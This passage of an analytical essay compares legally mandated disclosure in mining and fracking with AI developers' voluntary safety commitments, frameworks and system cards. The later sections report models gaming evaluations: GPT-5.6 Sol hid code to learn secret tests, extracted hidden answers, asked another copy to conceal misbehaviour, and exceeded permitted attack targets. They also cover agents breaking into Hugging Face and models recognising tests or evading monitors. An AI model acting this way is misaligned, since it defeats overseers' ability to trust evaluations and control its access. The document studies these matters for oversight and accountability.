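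The safety gains had a cost. At the affected coal mines, output per hour of work fell by 7.1% relative to other coal mines. Labour made up about an eighth of revenue, so the researchers put the extra cost at around 0.9% of revenue. (The paper's abstract, and Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, wrongly give 0.9% as the fall in productivity itself.)

The Upper Big Branch disaster, which led to the rule, might have improved safety without it, because public anger could have frightened large listed companies more than small private ones. To test this, the researchers looked at 2006, when accidents in West Virginia led to a different safety law that applied to every mine. Mines owned by listed companies and mines owned by private ones responded alike. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one earlier episode, and the 2010 disaster killed more than twice as many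 miners. If officials or journalists watched listed companies more closely after the second disaster than after the first, the researchers would have mistaken the effect of that attention for an effect of disclosure.

### How much did investors care?

The same study found signs that investors reacted. Before the rule, share prices hardly moved when the website posted an imminent danger order. Afterwards, when companies also had to announce the orders to investors, their shares fell by an average of 0.7% over five days. Among companies that made several announcements, shares fell by an average of about 2% over two days after the first, compared with 0.55% after later ones. Perhaps the first had a larger effect because some investors had not known that the company's mines were dangerous, or that it had mines at all.

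Chicago Booth reports that mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a company announced an order as when the order appeared only on the website. Funds that advertised themselves as socially responsible reacted most strongly. Fund managers may have already known about the danger but had a new reason to sell once their customers could easily find out about it.

A small fall in a company's share price can be large compared with a fine. For a company worth $5 billion, the average two-day fall of 0.41% is a loss of about $20 million, while all the safety fines on American mines in 2011 totaled about $152 million.

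The study gives good reason to think that the rule reduced injuries, but weaker reason to think that it did so through share prices. Of the 151 companies, 37 announced an order between 2010 and 2014, and the average fall in their share prices was only marginally statistically significant. Companies that never announced one may have improved safety to avoid having to, or for reasons that had little to do with investors. For example, senior managers had to certify the reports every quarter, and some may have been looking at their company's combined safety record for the first time.

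### Gas wells and salty rivers

In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, a company pumps water, sand and chemicals into deep rock to crack it and release oil or gas. Much of the water comes back up, along with very salty water from the rock. A 2005 federal law exempted most fracking from the rules on injecting chemicals underground, so companies did not have to say what they used. From 2010, a number of states began requiring companies to publish each well's exact location, its operator, the dates of the work and the chemicals in the fluid, usually on a website called FracFocus.

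Bonetti and colleagues studied the effect of these rules on rivers and lakes in 16 states from 2006 to 2019. Government agencies and researchers had been testing the water for years, so the study did not have to rely on the companies' figures. It used 325,351 measurements of four salts that are common in fracking wastewater: chloride, barium, strontium and bromide. Unlike many of the chemicals in the fluid, these salts don't break down.

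They compared areas that had fracked wells before the rules with nearby areas in the same state that never had any. After the rules took effect, average salt concentrations in the areas with wells fell by 9% to 14% relative to the others, depending on which neighbours they used. The fall was statistically significant for chloride, barium and strontium but not for bromide, which had the fewest measurements. When they left out comparison areas that were probably downstream of wells, and so might have been polluted too, the fall was larger, at about 17%.

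The timing of the improvement also suggests that it came from changes at the wells. In earlier work, the same researchers found that salt levels peak between 91 and 180 days after drilling begins, when a new well produces large amounts of wastewater. That peak was 22% smaller after the rules took effect. In four states with suitable records, spills and similar incidents became 5% to 6% less frequent. Companies drilled slightly fewer wells, but the researchers estimate that more than 90% of the improvement came from cleaner operation.

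Two further checks support the result. Phosphorus and other measures of water quality that have little to do with fracking showed no consistent change. Salt levels also did not fall significantly in areas that had only conventional wells, which the rules did not cover.

However, the comparison areas had no fracked wells, so they cannot show whether the whole industry was getting better at handling wastewater. The researchers rely on states having acted at different times, since an industry-wide improvement would not follow each state's timetable. But eleven of the sixteen rules took effect between August 2011 and January 2013, and Ohio and Pennsylvania supplied nearly half the measurements. A general improvement around 2012, or a change in those two states that the researchers missed, could account for part of the effect. They did allow for changes in other rules on drilling and wastewater,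 which made little difference to the result.

### Who put pressure on the drillers

Customers put little pressure on the fracking companies because they could not tell whose gas they were burning. Lawsuits were not much of a threat either, because several companies often worked in the same area and the salt in a river did not show which of them had polluted it.

Bonetti and colleagues think the pressure on companies came from local people. After the rules took effect, local newspapers published more articles about fracking and the environment, protests became more common, and local groups opposed to fracking reported more volunteers. Salt levels fell further in places that already had a local newspaper or environmental group, and in places where coverage or volunteering increased most. They also fell further where listed companies owned more of the wells, and in states that gave companies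 less time to file.

These patterns could have another explanation, because a county with a newspaper and an active environmental group may also have more demanding local officials, who would have pressed drillers to improve anyway. But the patterns do weaken the objection about timing, because an industry that was getting better everywhere would have no obvious reason to improve most where people were watching.

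Companies had good reason to fear local opposition, since it could lead a state to ban fracking. They could also afford to respond. The International Energy Agency has estimated that making a well less likely to leak costs about $800,000 and handling its wastewater properly costs about $1.6 million. A well costs $4 million to $12 million in total, so these precautions are expensive, but being unable to drill would cost companies much more.

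The forms listed the chemicals that companies put into a well, but the pollution that decreased was salt, most of which came up from the rock, and companies did not have to disclose what was in their wastewater. Operators also reported using a smaller share of hazardous chemicals after the rules, but the water improved no more where the mixture had become less toxic. Local people could learn from the forms where the wells were and who ran them, and this may have mattered more than the list of chemicals. But a company under pressure over its chemicals could also have changed the mixture without changing how it handled wastewater, which would have improved the published figures but not the rivers.

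### Trade secrets

Every state in the study lets a company withhold the name of a chemical it considers a trade secret. (AI developers give a similar reason for redacting parts of their safety reports.) The company still has to report how much of the chemical it used. A form might therefore show that a secret ingredient made up 0.02% of the fluid, without giving its name or standard identification number.

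Companies have a commercial reason to withhold ingredients. Bonetti and colleagues cite research by Fetter and others suggesting that, once the forms were public, drillers began copying the mixtures used at more productive wells. A company that spends years developing a better fluid may lose its advantage within months if it has to publish the recipe. But a company can also use the exemption to hide an ingredient because it is dangerous, and an outsider cannot tell from the form which reason applies.

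States differ in how much a company must do to claim the exemption. Bonetti and colleagues identified five conditions that a state might impose, and compared states that imposed at least two with those that imposed fewer. Water quality improved more in the stricter states, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that secrecy weakened the rules.

Secrecy probably matters less to some readers than to others. A protester needs to know where a well is and who operates it, and the exemption hides neither. But a neighbour who wants a laboratory to check her drinking water cannot order a test for an ingredient that the form doesn't name, even if it states the exact amount.

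## Voluntary safety reports by AI developers: what was promised and what was published

Unlike the drilling companies, which had a legal duty to file their forms, AI developers started with voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed the next year. They promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming, and to let outsiders do the same. They also promised to share information about risks and to guard their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. Other commitments covered rewards for people who report flaws, labels for AI-made images and sound, and research on harms to society.

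Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. Companies said they would report what each model could do, where it fell short and how they had tested its safety. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that nobody was responsible for monitoring whether companies kept any of the commitments. The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company could say it had promised nothing about a new model that was less powerful than a competitor's. The September text changed the comparison to the company's own best model.

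At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each would name the level at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. If no safeguard could achieve this, the company would not develop or deploy the model. But each company chose its own levels and tests. British insurers had similar freedom over their valuations after 1870, but they had to report them on a form set by Parliament.

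Anthropic had already published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count eleven other companies that have since adopted one. (California now makes large developers publish them.)

### Inside a framework and a system card

A framework consists largely of rules that require safeguards of a certain strength once a model reaches a certain level of danger. Anthropic's framework, for example, requires at least its "ASL-3" protections once a model reaches the threshold for giving dangerous help with chemical or biological weapons. These protections include programs that screen questions and answers, limits on who may use the model, and security against theft.

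Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, starts with recommendations for the whole industry. It then covers a Frontier Safety Roadmap (a public list of goals) and rules for regular Risk Reports, including what Anthropic may redact and when outsiders review them. It ends with governance and the commitments that depend on competitors.

One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic set it at the point where AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, since readers could have taken the threshold to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. If AI doubled researchers' productivity but a shortage of computing power held up their experiments, capabilities might improve only 20% faster, and Anthropic would still be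 far from the threshold.

A system card applies the framework to a particular model. It describes how the model might cause serious harm, the results of tests for those dangers and the safeguards in place. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic also reported that it did not think the model had met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The next day, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the announcement came in an amended prospectus for the company's coming share sale, and that Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, because the card covers one model and the prospectus covers the company's research as a whole. But someone who read only the card would have thought that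 Anthropic had not yet met the threshold.

Developers' judgments about whether a model has reached a capability threshold are partly a matter of opinion. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier threshold for automating research. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) conceded that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because these assessments depend on the impressions of people inside the company, a reader of a system card cannot redo them the way a Victorian actuary could redo an insurer's valuation.

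### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched the companies' own statements up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence of doing what it promised. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

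The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Every company had reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. The worst results were for the security of model weights, where eleven of the sixteen companies scored nothing and the average was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds the average cannot exceed 21%.)

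These scores measure what companies published, which can make their conduct look better or worse than it was. A company may guard its model weights well but not explain how, because a full description would help a thief. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to tell the public anything. A company can also score well without doing much. Fourteen of the sixteen got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, but half of the sixteen made no models that produce them. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the results cannot show whether signing changed anything.

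*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what companies had promised in twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues accept that the criteria are a severe standard for a young industry. But a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so inexperience explains only part of the shortfall.

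Vague wording explains much of the remaining shortfall. Every company scored below 25% for defining the risk it would accept, because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development. Outsiders can hardly show that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate", because the company decides what is appropriate. Some companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which would allow them all to relax their standards together. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

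Stelling and colleagues did not examine whether companies followed their frameworks, so a careless developer with a precise framework would score higher than a careful one with a vague framework.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired Wang and colleagues' method, scores developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, from the data and computing power used to build a model to its effects in use. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Changes to the questions and the companies assessed may explain part of the fall, just as adding substances to the list of toxic chemicals can raise a plant's reported releases. The index measures only what developers publish, so a developer could score well by candidly describing a dangerous model.

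The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, comes closer to measuring companies' conduct. Its AI Safety Index covers many practices besides the frameworks, and its expert graders also consider how models perform in outside safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a C+, in the December 2025 edition. The graders still depend on the companies for much of their evidence about internal practices.

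### Models that arrived before their reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but published no model card, its term for a system card, until 16 April. In the meantime, a Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental and would publish the card once the model was generally available. But the public could already use the model. If a developer may call the first two months of public use an experiment, it can publish at the end of that period and still claim to be on time.

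xAI took longer with Grok 4, which it released on 9 July 2025. Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish a model card until 20 August. It was not among the companies that signed the White House commitments. For six weeks, users had only the assurance that tests had taken place.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

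Anthropic had made the best-known promise to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's pledge to pause training had an exception from the start. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the policy "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if safety measures fall behind. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one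 of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

Anthropic had also revised requirements that it found hard to meet. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation, meaning efforts to bring out the most a model can do. Readers could hardly have discovered these lapses themselves. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, reasonably arguing that rushed tests would be worse. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It called this a minor revision, but the change came eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard.

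Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, went much further. It removed the language that implied Anthropic would pause. It kept the company's existing protections but turned stronger ones, such as security against theft by foreign states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic would adopt the stronger protections only if other companies did or if it had a clear lead.

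Version 3.0 also changed the threshold for automating research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risks. Two weeks before Version 3.0, the company had found it hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 met this threshold. The new version kept only the higher threshold, at which AI doubles the pace of progress, and no longer committed Anthropic to writing an affirmative case.

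In return, Anthropic promised to publish more. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from its models together, including unreleased ones that could pose significant extra risks, and gives Anthropic's reasons for carrying on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out an argument in numbered claims, one of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This gives critics specific claims to attack, and some have. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi notes that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, questioned a Risk Report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

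The Roadmap contains dated goals that do not bind the company. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of building an in-house method of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to match, by January 2027, the combined efforts of all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. On 19 October, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met the goal on 6 October, after comparing the method with bounty programmes it had run from April to September. The goal was precise enough that Anthropic could have missed it, but the company itself chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

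### Was the change honest or a broken promise?

Anthropic mainly argued that one company cannot make AI safe by pausing alone, because less careful developers would take the lead and the company that paused would lose influence over the technology. It also argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

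In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky defended the rewrite, which he had led. He thought some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. He also conceded that people could easily have thought the company had committed to pausing regardless of what its rivals did, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Some people had relied on the impression that Anthropic's policy was a commitment. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling him that the policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

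Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that openly dropping the pledge was better than the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and used its escape clause, which would have encouraged the company to pretend that its models added little to the danger. They still saw a loss, because a pause would have alarmed the public and perhaps moved governments to act, and a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the fuller reports.

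They also noted that Anthropic would largely be assessing its own work, because version 3.0 required outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met the research threshold gives some support to its argument about incentives. The company based the announcement on progress it expected but had not yet observed. A company that had to stop work at that point would have had a strong reason to wait for more evidence. But critics can also cite the announcement, because under version 3.0, meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to little more than pursuing the relevant goals on its own Roadmap. Readers therefore learned of the danger when the company had no duty to pause because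 of it.

### What has made developers hold back

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that publishing good practices starts a "Race to the Top". Many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He claims those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

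This is plausible, because a sought-after AI researcher can choose between employers, which a West Virginia miner often cannot do. But Amodei has an obvious interest in the claim, and he doesn't name the practice, calling it only "X". thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about why people join. The spread of frameworks to eleven more companies fits Amodei's account, but governments had also asked for them at Seoul.

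The ASL-3 protections are the best evidence that a published standard changed what a developer did. Anthropic's early policy required them for models above certain thresholds, and the company published its plans for them in October 2024, while it was still building them. Karnofsky stressed how much effort they took. Anthropic might have built some of them without the policy, and many of the security measures were already in place when it published the plans. But the policy specified what staff had to finish before releasing a more dangerous model.

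The releases that Anthropic withheld or delayed in 2026 are harder to credit to published standards. The company held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost it much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a personal blog. Readers had to take his word for this estimate, which he gave months after the event.

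On 30 November Amodei announced a further delay. Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

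Amodei denied that an incident had caused the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it then had. So the company did hold itself to a standard, but he described it as new. Since April, the published policy had stated only that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

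The dates also make it unlikely that the research threshold triggered the delay. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, two weeks before it declared the threshold met. Anthropic may have expected this, though, since an amended prospectus warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Outsiders had not seen the original November start date, so they could not confirm from Anthropic's announcement that it had moved. Tech Trenches still believes that something moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Here, the duty to tell investors the truth supported a safety claim that readers could not otherwise check.

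The same post points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose by about 7% on the day of Amodei's essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Outside scrutiny was also growing. On 5 November METR published a review based on interviews with Anthropic's staff and on the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the review found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. No system card would have included this evidence about Anthropic's conduct, and it came from people to whom Anthropic had given access. The review appeared after the October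 prospectus, so its publication cannot explain the decision to delay, though Anthropic's managers may have known what METR was finding.

Anthropic redacted much of the review. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. According to thezvi, neither has given them quite that much access, partly to protect intellectual property.

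## How an accurate AI safety figure can mislead

A developer can report every test result correctly and still give readers the wrong idea of a model. As with Equitable Life's valuations, the published figure depends heavily on choices made before it was calculated, so two testers can watch a model do the same things and give it very different scores.

### One model, three time horizons

METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's research, grades models by their "time horizon". It gives a model more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks as fast as they can. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on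 tasks that take an expert two hours. A model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that people often mistake the time horizon for the length of time a model can work alone.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions to learn about the secret tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon under three rules.

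| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

A model's success rate can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. For example, a model might attempt ten long tasks, solve three honestly, cheat on four and fail the other three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the four disputed tasks are excluded.

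Each rule has some merit. The usual one counts only honest work, but it may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheated might have managed the task anyway. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with programming it never did, though someone worried about hacking may care more that it could break into the test. Sol cheated so much that leaving the cheating out, which looks neutral, left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

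METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. A developer that published only the 11.3-hour figure would have followed METR's normal method exactly, but its readers would not have known that another rule gave a figure more than twenty times as large.

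The choice of tasks matters too. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore added other tasks, including much longer ones and some that call for judgement (described in Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Anyone who took a long horizon on software tasks as a measure of general research ability would have overrated these models.

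### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI, runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and even the goal. Ordinary people can solve all of the games. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for it on the same day. Astra's best score was 62.7% with one test harness and 99.9% with another.

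A test harness is the software, tools and context management around a model during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the "Standard" harness gives every company's model the same plain interface. The model can carry forward only what it writes in its notes. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

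The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best result in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's own tools. The higher score is usually the better guide to danger, because a criminal would use whatever set-up worked best. But to see how far one model is ahead of another, a reader has to compare their scores in the same harness.

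OpenAI cited Astra's 99.9% score in its launch announcement and declared the benchmark saturated. Many people then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which made Astra look almost thirteen times as good. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra's score was about eight times as high. TNW admits that its own launch report made the same comparison without a warning.

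### A low score that proves little

OpenAI had already discovered how much these settings mattered. In July it was puzzled by Sol's poor results on ARC-AGI-3, because the model had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI then let Sol keep its reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. With these changes, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

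This was an exercise in elicitation, and OpenAI had good reason to make the effort because the low score made its product look bad. When a test measures a dangerous ability, a low score is good news for the developer, so its staff don't have the same reason to question it.

A developer might report that its model completed 15% of the steps in a simulated cyberattack and conclude that the model poses no serious threat. If the testers had overlooked settings as important as the ones OpenAI found, the true figure might be 45%. The developer could still say that the model failed to complete most of the attack. Unless it stated beforehand what score would indicate a serious threat, it can describe almost any result as reassuring.

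Stelling and colleagues want frameworks to set this out in advance by specifying a measurable level of danger and the standard of protection a developer must meet once a model reaches that level. Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried to get the model to perform well. METR first runs a model on a small set of practice tasks, picks the harness that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to ability. After the main test, it checks whether the model had a large enough budget to finish. A low score after this work is stronger evidence of low ability than a low score from a developer's single run with the default settings.

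### Models that can tell they are being tested

An AI model's test results may be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use if it can tell that it is being tested, just as drivers' speed past a police car is a poor guide to their speed on an empty road. Some models can pick up signs that they are in a test. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the test environment.

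OpenAI also told METR about incidents during Sol's use inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring because the misbehaviour was fairly obvious and OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR added that it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

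Astra's results soon raised this difficulty. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built a test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. According to OpenAI, Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, while Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as one sign that Astra is its "most aligned" model, meaning the one that best follows users' intentions.

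That may be right. A real improvement could explain the fall from 48% to zero, but so could Astra learning to recognise this kind of test and behaving differently elsewhere. OpenAI made both the model and the test, so the result is weaker evidence than a surprise inspection would provide.

The significance of a report of zero failures also depends on the number of trials. A model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure. If a company then used it for a million similar tasks, it could expect about 30,000 failures.

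METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test cannot show whether a model has merely become better at evading its monitors. Finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Records of everyday work are useful because the model sees fewer signs that it is being tested. METR also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train Sol on the contents of its written reasoning. Penalising a model for writing down a bad intention may teach it to leave the intention out and act on it anyway.

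### Models that nobody outside has seen

Developers usually publish a system card when a model goes on sale, but their staff may have been using the model for months by then. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deals with models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as writing code for the next model or generating the data to train it. A model with bad aims, or one that an intruder had tampered with, could plant weaknesses in that code or corrupt the data before any customer had used the model.

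A system card can describe how a company's existing models helped build the new one but omit everything else the company uses them for. Charnock and colleagues would prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changed significantly. The questions they consider most important include how the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones, and what proportion of changes to the training system a human expert reviews.

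Estimates of Anthropic's progress can depend on whether they include unreleased models. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reported that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR put the figure at 1.9. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said the figures differed because it had included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

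The gap between the two figures is small compared with the uncertainty, since METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 included Anthropic's 1.7. Omitting the unreleased models had a greater effect on the apparent pattern of progress. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could believe that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. The unreleased models make that hard to believe.

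### Just under two

Anthropic set its own threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, estimates how close it is to that threshold, and decides when it has crossed it. In August 2026, its public Risk Report stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) presented this to investors as meaning that the work was not yet going twice as fast as it would without AI.

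METR read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

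That indicator, at 1.97, is consistent with what Anthropic told the public. But most people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would think the figure was still some way below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

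Even after METR's investigation, whether Anthropic's threshold had been met depended on how one read it. METR's figure of 1.9 compares recent progress with the pace before October 2025, whereas the threshold refers to the pace from 2018 to 2024. If capabilities rose by 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024 and by 12 a year in METR's baseline period, then 1.9 times METR's baseline is 22.8 points a year, or almost 2.3 times the 2018 to 2024 pace. If METR's baseline was only 8 points a year, the same 1.9 is about 1.5 times the 2018 to 2024 pace.

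The result also depends on whether the company counts only the progress that AI caused. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. Counting only that share of the extra 0.9 gives a factor of about 1.7. A company could choose any of these calculations in good faith, but some put it above the line and others below.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. A few days later, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met, one day after judging in its system card that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below it.

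A developer can also change its thresholds, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its lower research threshold. Anthropic gave reasons, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from an unjustified weakening unless the company publishes each change and the reason for it.

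### What the developers say in reply

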